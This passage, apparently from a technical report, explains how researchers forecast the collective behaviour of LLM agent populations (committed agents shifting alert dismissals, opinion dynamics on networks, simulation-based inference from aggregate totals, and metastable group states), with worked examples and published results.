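Each agent in these experiments reads about a security event, such as a large data transfer, and either escalates the alert to a human or dismisses it. All 12 agents use Llama 3.1 8B and judge the same alert throughout a run. In every round the program draws 12 random pairs, so an agent makes two decisions per round on average. As in Flint and colleagues' word-choosing experiments, partners choose without seeing each other's choice and are told in the prompt that matching choices are rewarded and different ones penalised, so they have an explicit reason to conform.

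Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including its own choice and its partner's. Agents can influence one another only through these memories. After 15 undisturbed rounds, the researchers replace *k* randomly chosen agents with committed agents that always dismiss the alert, and the run continues for 20 rounds. The forecast is of the average probability that the remaining ordinary agents dismiss the alert.

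The forecast uses only data from the undisturbed rounds of 12 runs. For each decision an agent made with a full memory, the researchers recorded *d*, the number of the five remembered partners that had dismissed the alert, and the agent's probability of dismissing it. They calculated this probability from the probabilities the language model assigned to the two answers. The response function *g*(*d*) is the average probability of dismissal for each value of *d*. The 12 runs supply about 3,600 usable decisions.

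### From the log to the forecast

Suppose that ordinary agents dismiss the alert with average probability *m*. In a group of *N* agents, *k* of them committed, a randomly chosen partner dismisses it with probability

φ = [(*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*] / *N*.

If the five remembered partners are independent draws from the group, the number of dismissals in an agent's memory follows a binomial distribution. The agent's average probability of dismissing the alert is then

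*F*(*m*) = Σ_*d* C(5, *d*) φ^*d* (1 − φ)^(5 − *d*) *g*(*d*).

The sum runs from *d* = 0 to *d* = 5, and C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* of the five memories. The forecast is the fixed point, where *F*(*m*) = *m*. Besides the mean-field approximation, the calculation assumes that committed agents change how many dismissals an agent remembers, but not how it responds to a given number of them.

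An invented response function, *g*(*d*) = 0.4 + 0.06*d*, keeps the arithmetic simple. The average number of remembered dismissals is 5φ, so *F*(*m*) = 0.4 + 0.3φ. Without committed agents, φ equals *m*, and solving *m* = 0.4 + 0.3*m* gives *m* = 0.571.

If four of the 12 agents are committed, φ = (8*m* + 4)/12. If the ordinary agents still dismissed the alert 57.1% of the time, φ would rise to 0.714 and their probability of dismissing it to 0.614. Because ordinary agents also remember one another's choices, this increase raises φ again. Repeating the calculation gives 0.623, then settles at 0.625. At this fixed point, φ is 0.75 and an agent remembers 3.75 dismissals on average, which gives 0.4 + 0.06 × 3.75 = 0.625.

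The formula for φ counts an agent among its own possible partners. Excluding the agent itself gives [(*N* − *k* − 1)*m* + *k*]/(*N* − 1), which changes the forecast in the example to 0.629. Magistrali and Shani used the simpler formula for their first three forecasts and the corrected one for larger groups.

### How close were the forecasts?

The researchers made *sealed forecasts*, recording the predictions and the scoring rule before running the experiments. They ran each experiment four times.

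| Committed agents | Forecast | Measured average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5986 | 0.6063 | 0.0077 |
| 4 | 0.6537 | 0.6581 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 0.6795 | 0.6849 | 0.0054 |

To pass, at least two of the three forecasts had to be within 0.05 of the measured average. This was a lenient test, since a guess of 0.65 in all three cases would also have passed. But a modeller with only the undisturbed logs would have had no reason to guess 0.65. The obvious guess, that the average would stay at its undisturbed level, was off by 0.11 on average.

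The forecasts were also more accurate than straight-line interpolation between averages from earlier runs with one, three and six committed agents. The interpolation had a mean error of 0.018, three times that of the forecasts. However, the researchers had used those earlier runs to help choose the type of model, so they already knew something about how such groups behave.

Errors this small are partly luck. With five committed agents, the four runs differed enough that their average has a standard error of about 0.017, three times the forecast's error. Two mistakes in the model also partly cancelled each other. For a given number of remembered dismissals, agents dismissed the alert more often than they had in the undisturbed rounds. This alone would have put the measured averages 0.016 to 0.028 above the forecasts. But the agents' memories did not follow the binomial distribution the model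 assumed, which lowered the averages by 0.010 to 0.021.

### Groups of 24 and 48

Magistrali and Shani then applied the same response function to larger groups and repeated some of the tests with 12 agents. Each cell below gives the forecast and then the measured average.

| Share of committed agents | 12 agents | 24 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 / 0.528 | 0.537 / 0.527 | 0.537 / 0.530 |
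| One third | 0.663 / 0.633 | 0.658 / 0.633 | 0.656 / 0.626 |
| One half | 0.717 / 0.688 | 0.710 / 0.681 | 0.707 / 0.674 |

All these forecasts are within 0.05 of the measured average, but every one is too high. The researchers had also calculated a 95% prediction band for each average, to allow for chance differences between runs. Across 12 conditions, including one with three committed agents and two repeats on a fixed hardware setup, the measured average fell below the band in eight. The averages also varied more from round to round than the model predicted, so a modeller who used it to estimate the range of likely outcomes would have been overconfident.

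The test of group size was not very demanding, because the model predicts that size has almost no effect when the share of committed agents stays the same. An agent in a group of 48 still remembers only five partners. If agents could see a count of everyone's choices, as in the majority-following experiments described earlier, their response might itself change with group size.

Part of the overestimate seems to come from a change of computers. The undisturbed logs and the first three tests ran on an Apple machine, while the later tests ran on Nvidia processors with different model-serving software. With four committed agents among 12, the measured average was 0.658 in the original test and 0.633 in the later one, although the method of averaging also differed slightly. Refitting the response function to undisturbed logs from the Nvidia machines removed only about a quarter of the error.

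A straight line fitted to the same logs predicted these ten conditions better than the separate averages for each *d*, with a mean error of 0.010 compared with 0.023. The separate averages did better on the three original tests, with an error of 0.006 compared with 0.017 for the line. It is therefore unclear which form of response function a modeller should choose in advance.

### Would querying one agent have worked as well?

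Magistrali and Shani also tried the approach from earlier sections. They gave a single agent invented histories that varied the number and position of the dismissals and the agent's own past choices, then simulated a group using the measured responses. The simulation overestimated the undisturbed average by 0.18. The forecast was wrong before any committed agents joined, so the error came from using one agent's responses to predict the behaviour of an ordinary group.

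Two very similar alerts show how much that step can matter. Both describe a routine backup. In one, a minor log record is missing, and in the other, the record arrived late and matches the rest. All the forecasts above concern the late-record alert. An agent without memories dismisses the missing-record alert 39% of the time and the late-record alert 34% of the time. In groups, the averages are about 26% and 54%, so the late-record alert becomes the one dismissed more often, and the gap grows from 5 to 28 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the order of the answers in the prompt. The single-agent figures average over both orders, while the groups saw only one, and the gap between the two alerts nearly vanished when dismissal came first.

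Single-agent measurements did predict the group's behavior well when an explicit rule prohibited dismissing an alert. But this case was easy to predict, because the agents dismissed the alert only about 1% of the time, even when six of the 12 were committed.

In a model fitted to logs, *g*(*d*) may reflect more than the effect of remembered dismissals, because the researchers did not assign the memories. An agent that remembers five dismissals has probably dismissed the alert several times itself, and its memory also contains its own past choices. The function can still predict well if agents that remember more dismissals continue to be the ones that have dismissed more often, but committed agents can change this pattern by filling an agent's memory with dismissals when it has mostly escalated. This may be one reason why the response to a given count shifted.

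The method also leaves out what agents say to one another. When agents could read the reasons that ordinary agents gave for their choices, the measured averages stayed between 0.41 and 0.52 with anywhere from one to six committed agents. A model that only counts dismissals predicted averages that were too high and did not stay flat.

### Fitting attraction, repulsion and individual leanings

The agents in those experiments were interchangeable and met at random. *Physics of Agents* deals with agents that have different personas and fixed connections. Its main data come from 9,600 simulated communities, each with 32 agents that discuss one question for eight rounds. The communities cover four small language models, 40 mathematics problems with two possible answers, and 20 political statements. Each agent has a short profile of a person when discussing a political statement, or the worked solution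 to a different problem when discussing mathematics.

Agents exchange messages over a network in which each link is friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt sorts incoming messages by whether the agent tends to agree or disagree with their source. In each round, an agent reads its neighbours' latest messages and answers the question five times. The majority answer becomes its recorded opinion, +1 or −1, and the agent then writes two sentences supporting it.

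The fitted rule gives the log-odds that an agent's next opinion is +1:

log-odds = (β₀ + β⁺)*S*⁺ + (β₀ − β⁻)*S*⁻ + *g*.

*S*⁺ is the sum of the friendly neighbours' current opinions, and *S*⁻ is the same sum for the unfriendly ones. β₀ measures the pull of any neighbour, β⁺ the extra attraction to a friendly one, and β⁻ the repulsion from an unfriendly one. Here *g* is the agent's own leaning on the question, not the response function from the alert experiments.

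Suppose β₀ is 0.8, β⁺ is 0.7, β⁻ is 0.6 and *g* is −0.5. An agent has two friendly neighbours at +1 and an unfriendly one at −1. Its log-odds of choosing +1 are 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2.3, which gives a 91% chance. If one of the friendly neighbours switches to −1, the friendly opinions cancel, the log-odds fall to −0.7, and the chance drops to 33%. The model is fitted by logistic regression, like the one De Nobili used, which takes many recorded updates and finds the parameter values that make the observed next opinions most probable.

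The model needs a leaning *g* even for questions on which it has no data, so the researchers calculate *g* from text. They summarise the meaning of each persona and each question as three numbers, then fit 16 weights that convert these numbers and their products into a leaning. The same weights give every agent a leaning on a new question before the discussion starts.

The three influence parameters are not separately identifiable because the data determine only the two sums in brackets. For example, raising β₀ by 0.1, lowering β⁺ by 0.1 and raising β⁻ by 0.1 leaves every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore estimated β₀ first and held it fixed while fitting the other two.

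The total weight on a friendly neighbour was between 0.99 and 3.03 across the four models and two kinds of question. The weight on an unfriendly neighbour was never above 0.73, but it was positive in six of the eight cases, so agents moved slightly towards neighbours they supposedly tended to disagree with. Only GPT-4o mini on political statements showed clear repulsion. A simpler rule took the labels on the links at face value and assumed that friendly neighbours attracted agents as strongly as unfriendly ones repelled them. It did little better than chance in several cases.

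For all four models, friendly neighbours with the right answer to a mathematics problem also had more influence than those with the wrong one. The main rule gives both groups the same weight because it does not use the content of their messages.

### Predicting new questions and new networks

The researchers fitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average accuracy across four groups of agents, divided by whether their opinion changed and whether the result was +1 or −1. Opinions rarely change, so a rule that always predicts no change would have high plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy in predicting the next round is only 50%.

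On new questions and new random networks, the rule predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%. A baseline that replaced the network with the average opinion of the whole group had a balanced accuracy of 54% to 73%. Forecasting all eight rounds from the initial opinions alone is harder. The table gives the balanced accuracy of these forecasts, in per cent.

| Model and questions | No change from the start | Own leaning only | Leaning and group average | Full rule |
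|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, political | 64.0 | 48.9 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3n, political | 59.3 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, political | 65.1 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 61.7 | 45.6 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 55.0 | 49.3 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 62.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, mathematics | 53.2 | 45.4 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
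| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 56.8 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The full rule has the highest balanced accuracy in every row, but in three of them it leads the group-average baseline by at most one point. On plain accuracy (the share of opinions predicted correctly), a simpler baseline beat it in six of the eight rows. Balanced accuracy is the better measure if the goal is to predict which agents will change opinion. The network may be unnecessary for predicting how many agents will hold each opinion after eight rounds.

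For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also tested the full rule on three types of network not used in the fitting, such as square grids with only friendly links. Balanced accuracy was between 85% and 98% for the next round and between 60% and 89% for all eight rounds. The full rule beat every baseline on these networks too, except for one near-tie with the simpler equal-strength rule.

To see whether the rule produces realistic groups, the researchers compared the predicted and actual shares of five outcomes, such as a majority that persists and a majority that switches sides. The shares differed by about three percentage points for mathematics and five for political statements. The rule was less accurate about individuals, since it produced too many agents that kept changing their answers. It also can't predict which outcome a particular group will reach. Any rule's accuracy at this may be limited,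 because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

Itkin's reanalysis of these records gives a less favourable picture of the size of the errors. Itkin's rules used neighbours' opinions but no information about personas or questions. For Qwen agents on mathematics problems, the forecast of average opinion was off by the equivalent of about 25 percentage points of support. In five of the 16 settings, assuming that no agent would change its opinion gave a better forecast of the average than the rules did.

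A good fit to a population's total can also hide errors for parts of it. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026) fitted a logistic rule to simulated agents' decisions to share news. The rule followed overall engagement closely, slightly underestimating it early on and overestimating it later, but it fitted reactions to peaceful events better than reactions to violent ones.

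*Physics of Agents* reports one test with a larger group and newer models, in which 32 agents running GPT-5.6 and 32 running DeepSeek V4 discussed the same questions. The full rule predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of about 80%. But when predicting complete discussions of mathematics problems, the group-average baseline beat the full rule, 71% to 67%. The researchers refitted the rule to the 64-agent group and tested it on the same network, so the test doesn't show whether a rule fitted to a small group can predict a large one.

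### What the modeller has to observe

| | Magistrali and Shani | *Physics of Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | Probability of each choice | Majority of five answers |
| Information about others | Choices of the last five partners | Every neighbour's current opinion, and whether each link is friendly |
| Differences between agents | None in the model | Text of each persona |
| Subject of the decision | A separate fit for each alert | Text of each question |
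| Data for one fit | About 3,600 decisions | Roughly 80,000 to 160,000 updates |
| New conditions tested | Committed agents and larger groups | New questions and new networks |

The alert experiments need much less data because they estimate only six numbers. Three undisturbed runs instead of 12 were enough to keep all three original forecasts within 0.05. But the fit is valid for only one alert, and a marketplace that introduced a third contract would have to repeat the fitting. The rule in *Physics of Agents* can be applied to a new question immediately, but it requires the network and the text of every persona, and an outsider rarely has either.

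Both studies also recorded more than an ordinary log would contain. A marketplace log records one choice of contract A, rather than five choices or the agent's 60% chance of choosing A. The modeller can still estimate that probability from the share of agents that chose A in similar situations, but needs more records for the same precision.

Some evidence from people suggests that a rule of this kind can be fitted outside the laboratory. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (Achitouv and Chavalarias, 2026) fits one to a year of records from the Twitter debate on climate change. The rule combines a person's bias, the influence of others and a tendency to keep the same opinion. Simulations on the recorded networks reproduced how opinions changed, but the parameters varied over time, and each simulation used values estimated from the period it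 reproduced. To forecast the following month, a modeller would also have to forecast the parameters.

### Situations missing from the log

Logs from undisturbed runs contain few examples of the situations that committed agents create. In the undisturbed runs with the late-record alert, only 185 of the roughly 3,600 usable decisions (about 5%) came from an agent that remembered five dismissals. With five committed agents, the model implies that 36% of memories contain five dismissals, so its predictions depend much more on the value measured from those 185 decisions.

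The missing-record alert shows how a model fitted to ordinary records can fail. Ordinary agents dismissed the alert only about a quarter of the time, so the undisturbed log contained 97 decisions by agents that remembered four dismissals and 11 by agents that remembered five. With six committed agents, about two-thirds of memories should contain four or five dismissals. The sealed forecast for the last three of thirty rounds was too low, at 0.478 against a measured average of 0.596. Thin data may not be the only cause, since the agents' response to a given count may also have changed, but that change could not have been detected from the log either. If the log had recorded only actions, an estimate from the 11 decisions would have had a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

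De Nobili encountered the same problem in a population with no committed agents. Mistral 7B agents preferred "yes" so strongly that an agent almost never had four neighbours answering "no". To estimate how an agent would respond in that situation, De Nobili had to combine records from several temperature settings. The more uniform a population is, the less its log shows about how agents would respond to disagreement.

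Some logs contain no useful variation. Magistrali and Shani wanted to repeat their forecasts with other models, but two Qwen models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 were almost certain to escalate or almost certain to dismiss nearly every alert, so the forecasts rest on a single language model. *Physics of Agents* avoided this problem by asking each agent every candidate question eight times and keeping the questions with the most varied answers. Its results therefore apply to questions that agents answer inconsistently, but agents on a real platform may answer many questions consistently.

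Before trusting a forecast, a modeller can check how often the log contains the situations the forecast depends on. Suppose marketplace agents remember their last five deals and 30% of partners use contract A. Only 0.24% of memories will then contain five uses of A, or about 24 in a log of 10,000 decisions. If the new fleet raises the share of partners using A to 70%, that figure rises to 17%. The forecast would depend heavily on those 24 decisions, so the operator should first collect more like them, for example by letting a few agents that always use A trade with a small part of the market.

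## What can be inferred when only total outcomes are visible?

A regulator or other outsider to the marketplace has no log of individual decisions and may see only the daily price, the number of deals or the share of deals that used contract A. A modeller can still learn something about the agents' decision rules from such totals, but often less than a model's good fit to them suggests.

### Three explanations for the same average

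Suppose that 70 of 100 agents buy on an average day. Each agent might independently buy with probability 0.7, or 70 agents might always buy and the other 30 never buy. The agents might also all follow a shared signal, such as a price alert, so that all of them buy on 70% of days and none buy on the rest.

The three populations have the same average daily total, but their totals vary by very different amounts. If the agents choose independently, each choice has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variances of the 100 choices add up to 21, so the total typically differs from 70 by about 5. With fixed habits, the total never changes. With a shared signal, the total is 30 above the average on 70% of days and 70 below it on the others, so the variance is 0.7 × 30² + 0.3 × 70² = 2,100.

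| What the modeller sees | Independent choice | Fixed habit | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily total | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Variance of the daily total | 21 | 0 | 2,100 |
| One agent's record | Buys on 70% of days | Always or never buys | Buys on 70% of days |
| Chance that two random agents both buy on a given day | 49% | 49% | 70% |

One agent's record is enough to recognise fixed habits, but not to distinguish independent choice from a shared signal. Those two cases differ in whether the agents buy on the same days, so the modeller must line up the agents' records by date or look at the daily totals. Studying all 100 records one at a time doesn't show this. Neither does querying a single agent 200 times, which gives the probability of 0.7 but not whether other agents buy at the same moment.

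Real populations usually fall between these extremes. Suppose each agent follows the shared signal with probability *c* on any given day and otherwise decides independently. The variance of the total is then 21 × (1 + 99*c*²). Even if each agent follows the signal only a fifth of the time, the variance is 104, about five times its value under independent choice.

### Propose, simulate and compare

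In this example, a modeller can work out *c* from the variance with a formula. Most agent-based models have no such formula, because a vast number of different sequences of individual actions could produce the same totals. The modeller therefore can't calculate the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed record for given parameter values. Simulation takes its place:

1. Propose a family of rules with a few unknown parameters, and a plausible range for each parameter.
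2. Choose parameter values and simulate the population.
3. Reduce the simulated record to a few summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the daily total.
4. Compare them with the same statistics from the real record.
5. Repeat with other values and keep those that come close.

If the real record has a mean of 70 and a variance of 104, values of *c* near 0.2 remain possible, but *c* = 0.5 is ruled out because it gives a variance of 541.

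The *method of simulated moments* looks for the single set of parameter values θ that minimises

*J*(θ) = (*g* − *ĝ*(θ))′ *W* (*g* − *ĝ*(θ)).

Here *g* lists the statistics of the real record, *ĝ*(θ) lists their averages over one or more simulations, and the matrix *W* sets how much each mismatch counts. The amount of computation depends on how many values of θ the search has to try. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models*, point out that methods of this kind produce one best estimate, although a modeller often needs to know which other values are plausible.

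The result also depends on which statistics the modeller chooses to match. Suppose that 63 agents always buy, 27 never buy, and the remaining 10 all follow a shared signal on which they buy 70% of the time. The daily total is always either 63 or 73, but its mean of 70 and variance of 21 are the same as if all 100 agents chose independently, each with a 70% chance of buying. A modeller who matched only the mean and variance could not tell the two populations apart.

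*Approximate Bayesian computation* keeps many sets of parameter values instead of one. The modeller repeatedly draws a set at random from the plausible ranges (the *prior*), runs a simulation with it, and accepts the set if the distance between the simulated and real statistics is below a tolerance ε. The accepted sets approximate the *posterior*, the distribution of parameter values that remain plausible given the record. A smaller ε improves the approximation but rejects more simulations. If one simulation in a thousand is close enough, accepting 1,000 sets takes about a million simulations. Dyer and colleagues estimate that this and similar older methods typically need many hundreds of thousands of simulations.

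*Neural posterior estimation* uses every simulation. The modeller draws parameter values θ from the prior, simulates a record *x* for each, and trains a neural network *q* to recover the values from the record by maximising

Σ log *q*(θ | *x*)

over all the simulated pairs. The network's output is a whole distribution, which is wide when many different values could have produced similar records. A second network can learn the summary statistics at the same time, so the modeller doesn't have to choose them. After training, the network can analyse a new record without further simulations. A sequential version instead runs later simulations only with values that look plausible for one particular record. This is often more efficient, but the modeller can no longer rely on the network for other records.

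### How many simulations are enough?

To measure accuracy, researchers use models simple enough that the correct posterior can be computed by other means. One is the Brock–Hommes model, in which traders switch between four ways of forecasting a price. Dyer and colleagues compared sequential neural estimation, which used 10,000 simulations, with an older method that used 150,000 to estimate the likelihood. They measured error as the average distance probability would have to move to turn the estimated posterior into the correct one. The neural method's error was 0.48 in one setting, against 0.69 for the older method, and 0.15 against 0.30 in another. Using hand-picked statistics instead of learned ones reduced the error to 0.34 in the first setting but doubled it in the second.

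A more recent method needs only a tenth as many simulations. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, ran 1,000 simulations of the Brock–Hommes model and trained an additional network on them to generate 9,000 synthetic examples. Compared with using 10,000 real simulations, this cut the running time from 65–68 minutes to 10–16 and reduced the average error in both the smoother and the noisier setting, though the median error did not improve in the noisier one. With the other components held fixed, adding synthetic examples improved nine of ten fits in the smoother setting but worsened eight of ten in the noisier one, so the gain can't come from the synthetic examples alone. The study used only one simulated record per setting.

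### A market with two strategies

The Franke–Westerhoff model is a harder case, because its likelihood is not available. It describes a market with two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to some underlying value, and chartists expect the latest price movement to continue. If *p*(*t*) is the logarithm of the price and *v* the logarithm of the underlying value, their average orders are

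*F*(*t*) = *v* − *p*(*t*) + noise,

*C*(*t*) = 0.9 × [*p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1)] + noise.

The price then moves in the direction of the combined orders:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) + 0.01 × [*n* × *F*(*t*) + (1 − *n*) × *C*(*t*)].

The fraction of fundamentalists, *n*, changes as traders move to the more successful strategy:

*n* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)), with *a* = 2.1 + α × (fundamentalists' wealth − chartists' wealth).

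If both strategies have done equally well, *a* is 2.1 and 89% of traders are fundamentalists. Wealth here is a running average of trading gains, and a parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how slowly old gains fade from it. The modeller sees only the returns (changes in *p*) and tries to infer α, η and σ, where σ is the size of the noise in the chartists' orders.

Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, trained a network on 10,000 simulations of a version in which traders switch strategy less readily, then adapted it to the version above with 2,500 new simulations for each record. Across about 100 simulated records, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the parameter and the adaptation method. With this many records, a difference of three points could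 easily be chance. Networks trained from scratch reached 86% to 92%, so starting from the old network brought no clear gain in coverage.

A narrower interval means that the returns provide more information about a parameter. The 90% interval covered about a quarter of the range the researchers considered plausible beforehand for σ, 61% to 67% for η, and about 87% for α. Without any data, the central 90% interval for α would already cover 90% of its range, so a record of about 100 returns provides almost no information about how strongly wealth influences the choice of strategy.

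A plausible reason is that large values of α all have nearly the same effect. If the chartists' wealth is ahead by 0.003, then with α = 3,000, *a* is −6.9 and only 0.1% of traders remain fundamentalists. With α = 12,000, practically none do. The price barely changes, even though α is four times as large. The method of simulated moments would still return a single number for α, which a modeller might mistake for a measurement.

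### Checking the inference procedure

When nobody can compute the correct posterior, *simulation-based calibration* offers an indirect check. It uses records whose true parameter values are known because the modeller generated them:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior and treat them as the truth.
2. Simulate a record with these values.
3. Apply the inference procedure to the record and draw, say, 999 values from the resulting posterior.
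4. Count how many of the 999 lie below the true value.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the procedure is correct, every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely, so the true value should fall in the lowest tenth in about 10% of repetitions. Too many counts at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, and too many at one end mean the estimates are biased.

Dyer and colleagues repeated these steps 5,000 times for the Franke–Westerhoff model, using a network trained on 10,000 simulations. The counts were mostly as even as would be expected by chance, though the true α ranked high slightly too often, which suggests the estimates of α were a little low. Each repetition needed only one new simulation because the network was already trained. With the older methods, even 1,000 repetitions could take around a hundred million simulations.

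A procedure that ignored the record and always returned the prior would still pass this check, because a true value drawn from the prior is equally likely to have any rank among other draws from it. The modeller therefore also has to look at the width of the posteriors, as the case of α shows.

The other limit, which matters more for AI agents, is that every record in the check comes from the proposed family of rules, so the check can't show whether the real population follows rules from that family. A network could pass the check perfectly for the Franke–Westerhoff model and then estimate α, η and σ for a market whose agents are neither fundamentalists nor chartists.

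### When the proposed family is wrong

No theory specifies the right family of decision rules for AI agents, so any proposed family is probably wrong to some degree. This is an added problem for neural methods, because a real record may look unlike anything in the training data.

In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using a model of how quickly people choose between two options. They replaced 10% of the simulated responses with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both, none of which the model allowed for. They compared the network's posteriors with those from a slower, highly accurate method that used the same incorrect model. The median discrepancy was 0.25 without the replacements, 0.55 with slow responses, 1.90 with the mixture and 2.66 with fast guesses.

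The network therefore did not even compute what the incorrect model implied. This error was not visible in its output, which still looked like an ordinary posterior. The slower method avoids the error, but its estimates can still mislead because they also rest on the wrong model.

To detect such cases, Schmitt and colleagues trained the summary network so that the statistics of simulated records follow a standard bell curve in several dimensions. Their test flags a real record if its statistics lie unusually far from this distribution compared with those of fresh simulations. They tried it on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, using data from three altered versions that each left out one component, such as public interventions. With a single time series, the test detected the alteration in 63% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the version. With five series, it detected the alteration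 in nearly all cases.

A marketplace usually has only one history. Splitting that history into five pieces would not give five independent series, because each piece starts in the state where the previous one ended.

Summary statistics don't reveal some faults in a model. In a simple test of estimating two averages, a network with two summary statistics failed to detect that the data were noisier than the model assumed. A network with four detected it, but the fault also affected its estimates more. A modeller may therefore want a large set of statistics for detecting errors and a small one for estimating parameters.

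### Several families that fit

A record can also be compatible with several families, as the power laws on Moltbook were. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, studied this problem with epidemics, where the rival rules are ways a disease might spread. They trained a network to estimate each model's *evidence*, the probability density the model assigns to the observed record, averaged over its prior. Their test rejects a model if its evidence is lower for the observed record than for nearly all records simulated from that model.

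One experiment simulated 1,000 small epidemics in which infection passed from person to person, and recorded only the total share infected at ten points in time. One of the incorrect models gave everyone a constant risk of infection, however many others were infected. Testing that model is like testing whether agents in a population act independently or copy one another. The test rejected the constant-risk model in only 42% of the epidemics, and it rejected a model in which nobody recovers equally often.

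Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would have been worse, because it would never have selected the correct model. The constant-risk model had the smallest error in 90% of the epidemics and the no-recovery model in the other 10%. The correct model's simulations varied more from run to run, which increased their average distance from the record.

Chatha and colleagues then studied a real influenza outbreak in 1971 on Tristan da Cunha, an island with 284 inhabitants. The outbreak had two waves, and 92 people fell ill twice. The researchers fitted seven explanations to the daily number of cases, including a mutation of the virus and a delay before people became immune. Five of the seven had similar prediction errors, between 0.024 and 0.028, and the test rejected none of the seven at the 5% level.

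One of the surviving explanations assumed that nobody could be infected twice. The records of individual patients rule it out immediately, but the daily totals were too noisy to do so. Comparing the evidence for the models was more informative than testing each model separately. The comparison counted strongly against this explanation and favoured the mutation and the delay in immunity. An earlier analysis had also favoured the delay but had ranked the mutation lower.

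Even within one family of models, different parameter values can produce the same totals. In *Bayesian Calibration of Differentiable Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) simulated COVID-19 among about 250,000 residents of a London borough and tried to recover how easily it spread in households, schools and companies. With 2,500 simulations, they obtained a posterior that included the true values. But because they used only the total number of infections, higher transmission in households could offset lower transmission in companies. Both combinations reproduce the past total, but they would give different forecasts if the companies closed.

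In the marketplace, a strong response to discounts and a weak response to other agents could likewise produce the same totals as the reverse. The two responses are hard to separate even with individual logs. Separate totals for sellers that offered discounts and sellers that did not would narrow the possibilities.

### Agents built on the same model

The shared-signal explanation is especially important for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same language model. If a change in the price or the news makes one agent more likely to buy, it probably does the same to others with similar instructions, although their choices can still differ because each answer involves chance.

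Suppose 100 agents use the same model. On 60% of days the news is good and each agent buys with probability 0.9, and on the other days the probability is 0.4. On average, 70 agents buy. If *p* is the probability on a given day, the variance of the total is

*N* × average of *p*(1 − *p*) + *N*² × variance of *p*.

The agents' separate random choices contribute 15 to the variance of the daily total, and the news contributes 600. The total therefore has a standard deviation of about 25, compared with about 5 if the agents chose independently.

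The shared term also keeps the variation in the share of agents that buy from falling below a fixed level as the population grows. Suppose each of the marketplace's agents buys 70% of the time and follows a shared signal on one occasion in ten. The share that buys has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points with 4,000 agents, and still 4.6 with 8,000. If the agents chose independently, it would be 0.7 points with 4,000 agents and 0.5 with 8,000. The shared signal creates a correlation of only 0.01 between any two agents, which a modeller would hardly notice in their records.

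In the first DX trading fleet, described earlier, nearly half of the agents once bought the same token within an hour. Usually, though, some agents were buying a token while others sold it, so different user instructions can offset much of what the agents have in common.

Large swings in a total can come from the language model, from agents copying one another, or from a price change that would move any trader, so the swings alone do not prove that the model is responsible. Timing can help, because copying takes time to spread while a common signal can reach everyone at once, but a daily total hides such differences.

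Separate totals for groups of agents are more useful. In another experiment by Chatha and colleagues, people in five age groups differed in how easily they caught a disease. The test used the final number of cases in each group, and it rejected a model that treated everyone alike in about half of 1,000 epidemics. A marketplace operator could publish daily purchase totals for each language model that agents run on. If purchases by agents on one model jump while the others barely change, the cause is probably specific to that model, such as an update by its provider. If purchases jump in all the groups together, the cause is more likely to be a signal that reaches every agent, such as the price.

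## Can the models predict tipping points and recovery?

Suppose most agents in the marketplace use contract A, and a firm sends in a fleet of committed agents that always use contract B. A month later the firm withdraws them. The ordinary agents might go back to A, or they might keep using B because everyone around them now does. To predict which will happen, the modeller needs to know whether the population has one stable state or two. A forecast of the average during that month, like those fitted to logs earlier, doesn't provide this information.

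Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether groups recover after committed agents leave. De Marzo and colleagues found groups that stayed in their new state, while Magistrali and Shani found groups that returned to their previous one.

### Groups that stay where they are pushed

De Marzo and colleagues started groups of 50 agents with different splits of opinion and let one agent at a time reconsider. Agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups moved toward self-identification and others moved further away from it. When 90% started on biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there.

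Such a state is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts a long time even though another state fits the agents' own leanings better. It can still end if enough agents happen to choose the other option at about the same time, but the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with group size. For agents with β = 1.5 (the pull of the majority) and *h* = 0.1 (the agent's own leaning), every additional hundred agents multiplies the wait by about five, so a group of 50 may escape soon while a group of 4,000 practically never would.

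Some groups do not get stuck. Gemma agents always returned from "fossil fuels" to "renewable energy", and agents running Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

### Deriving the boundary

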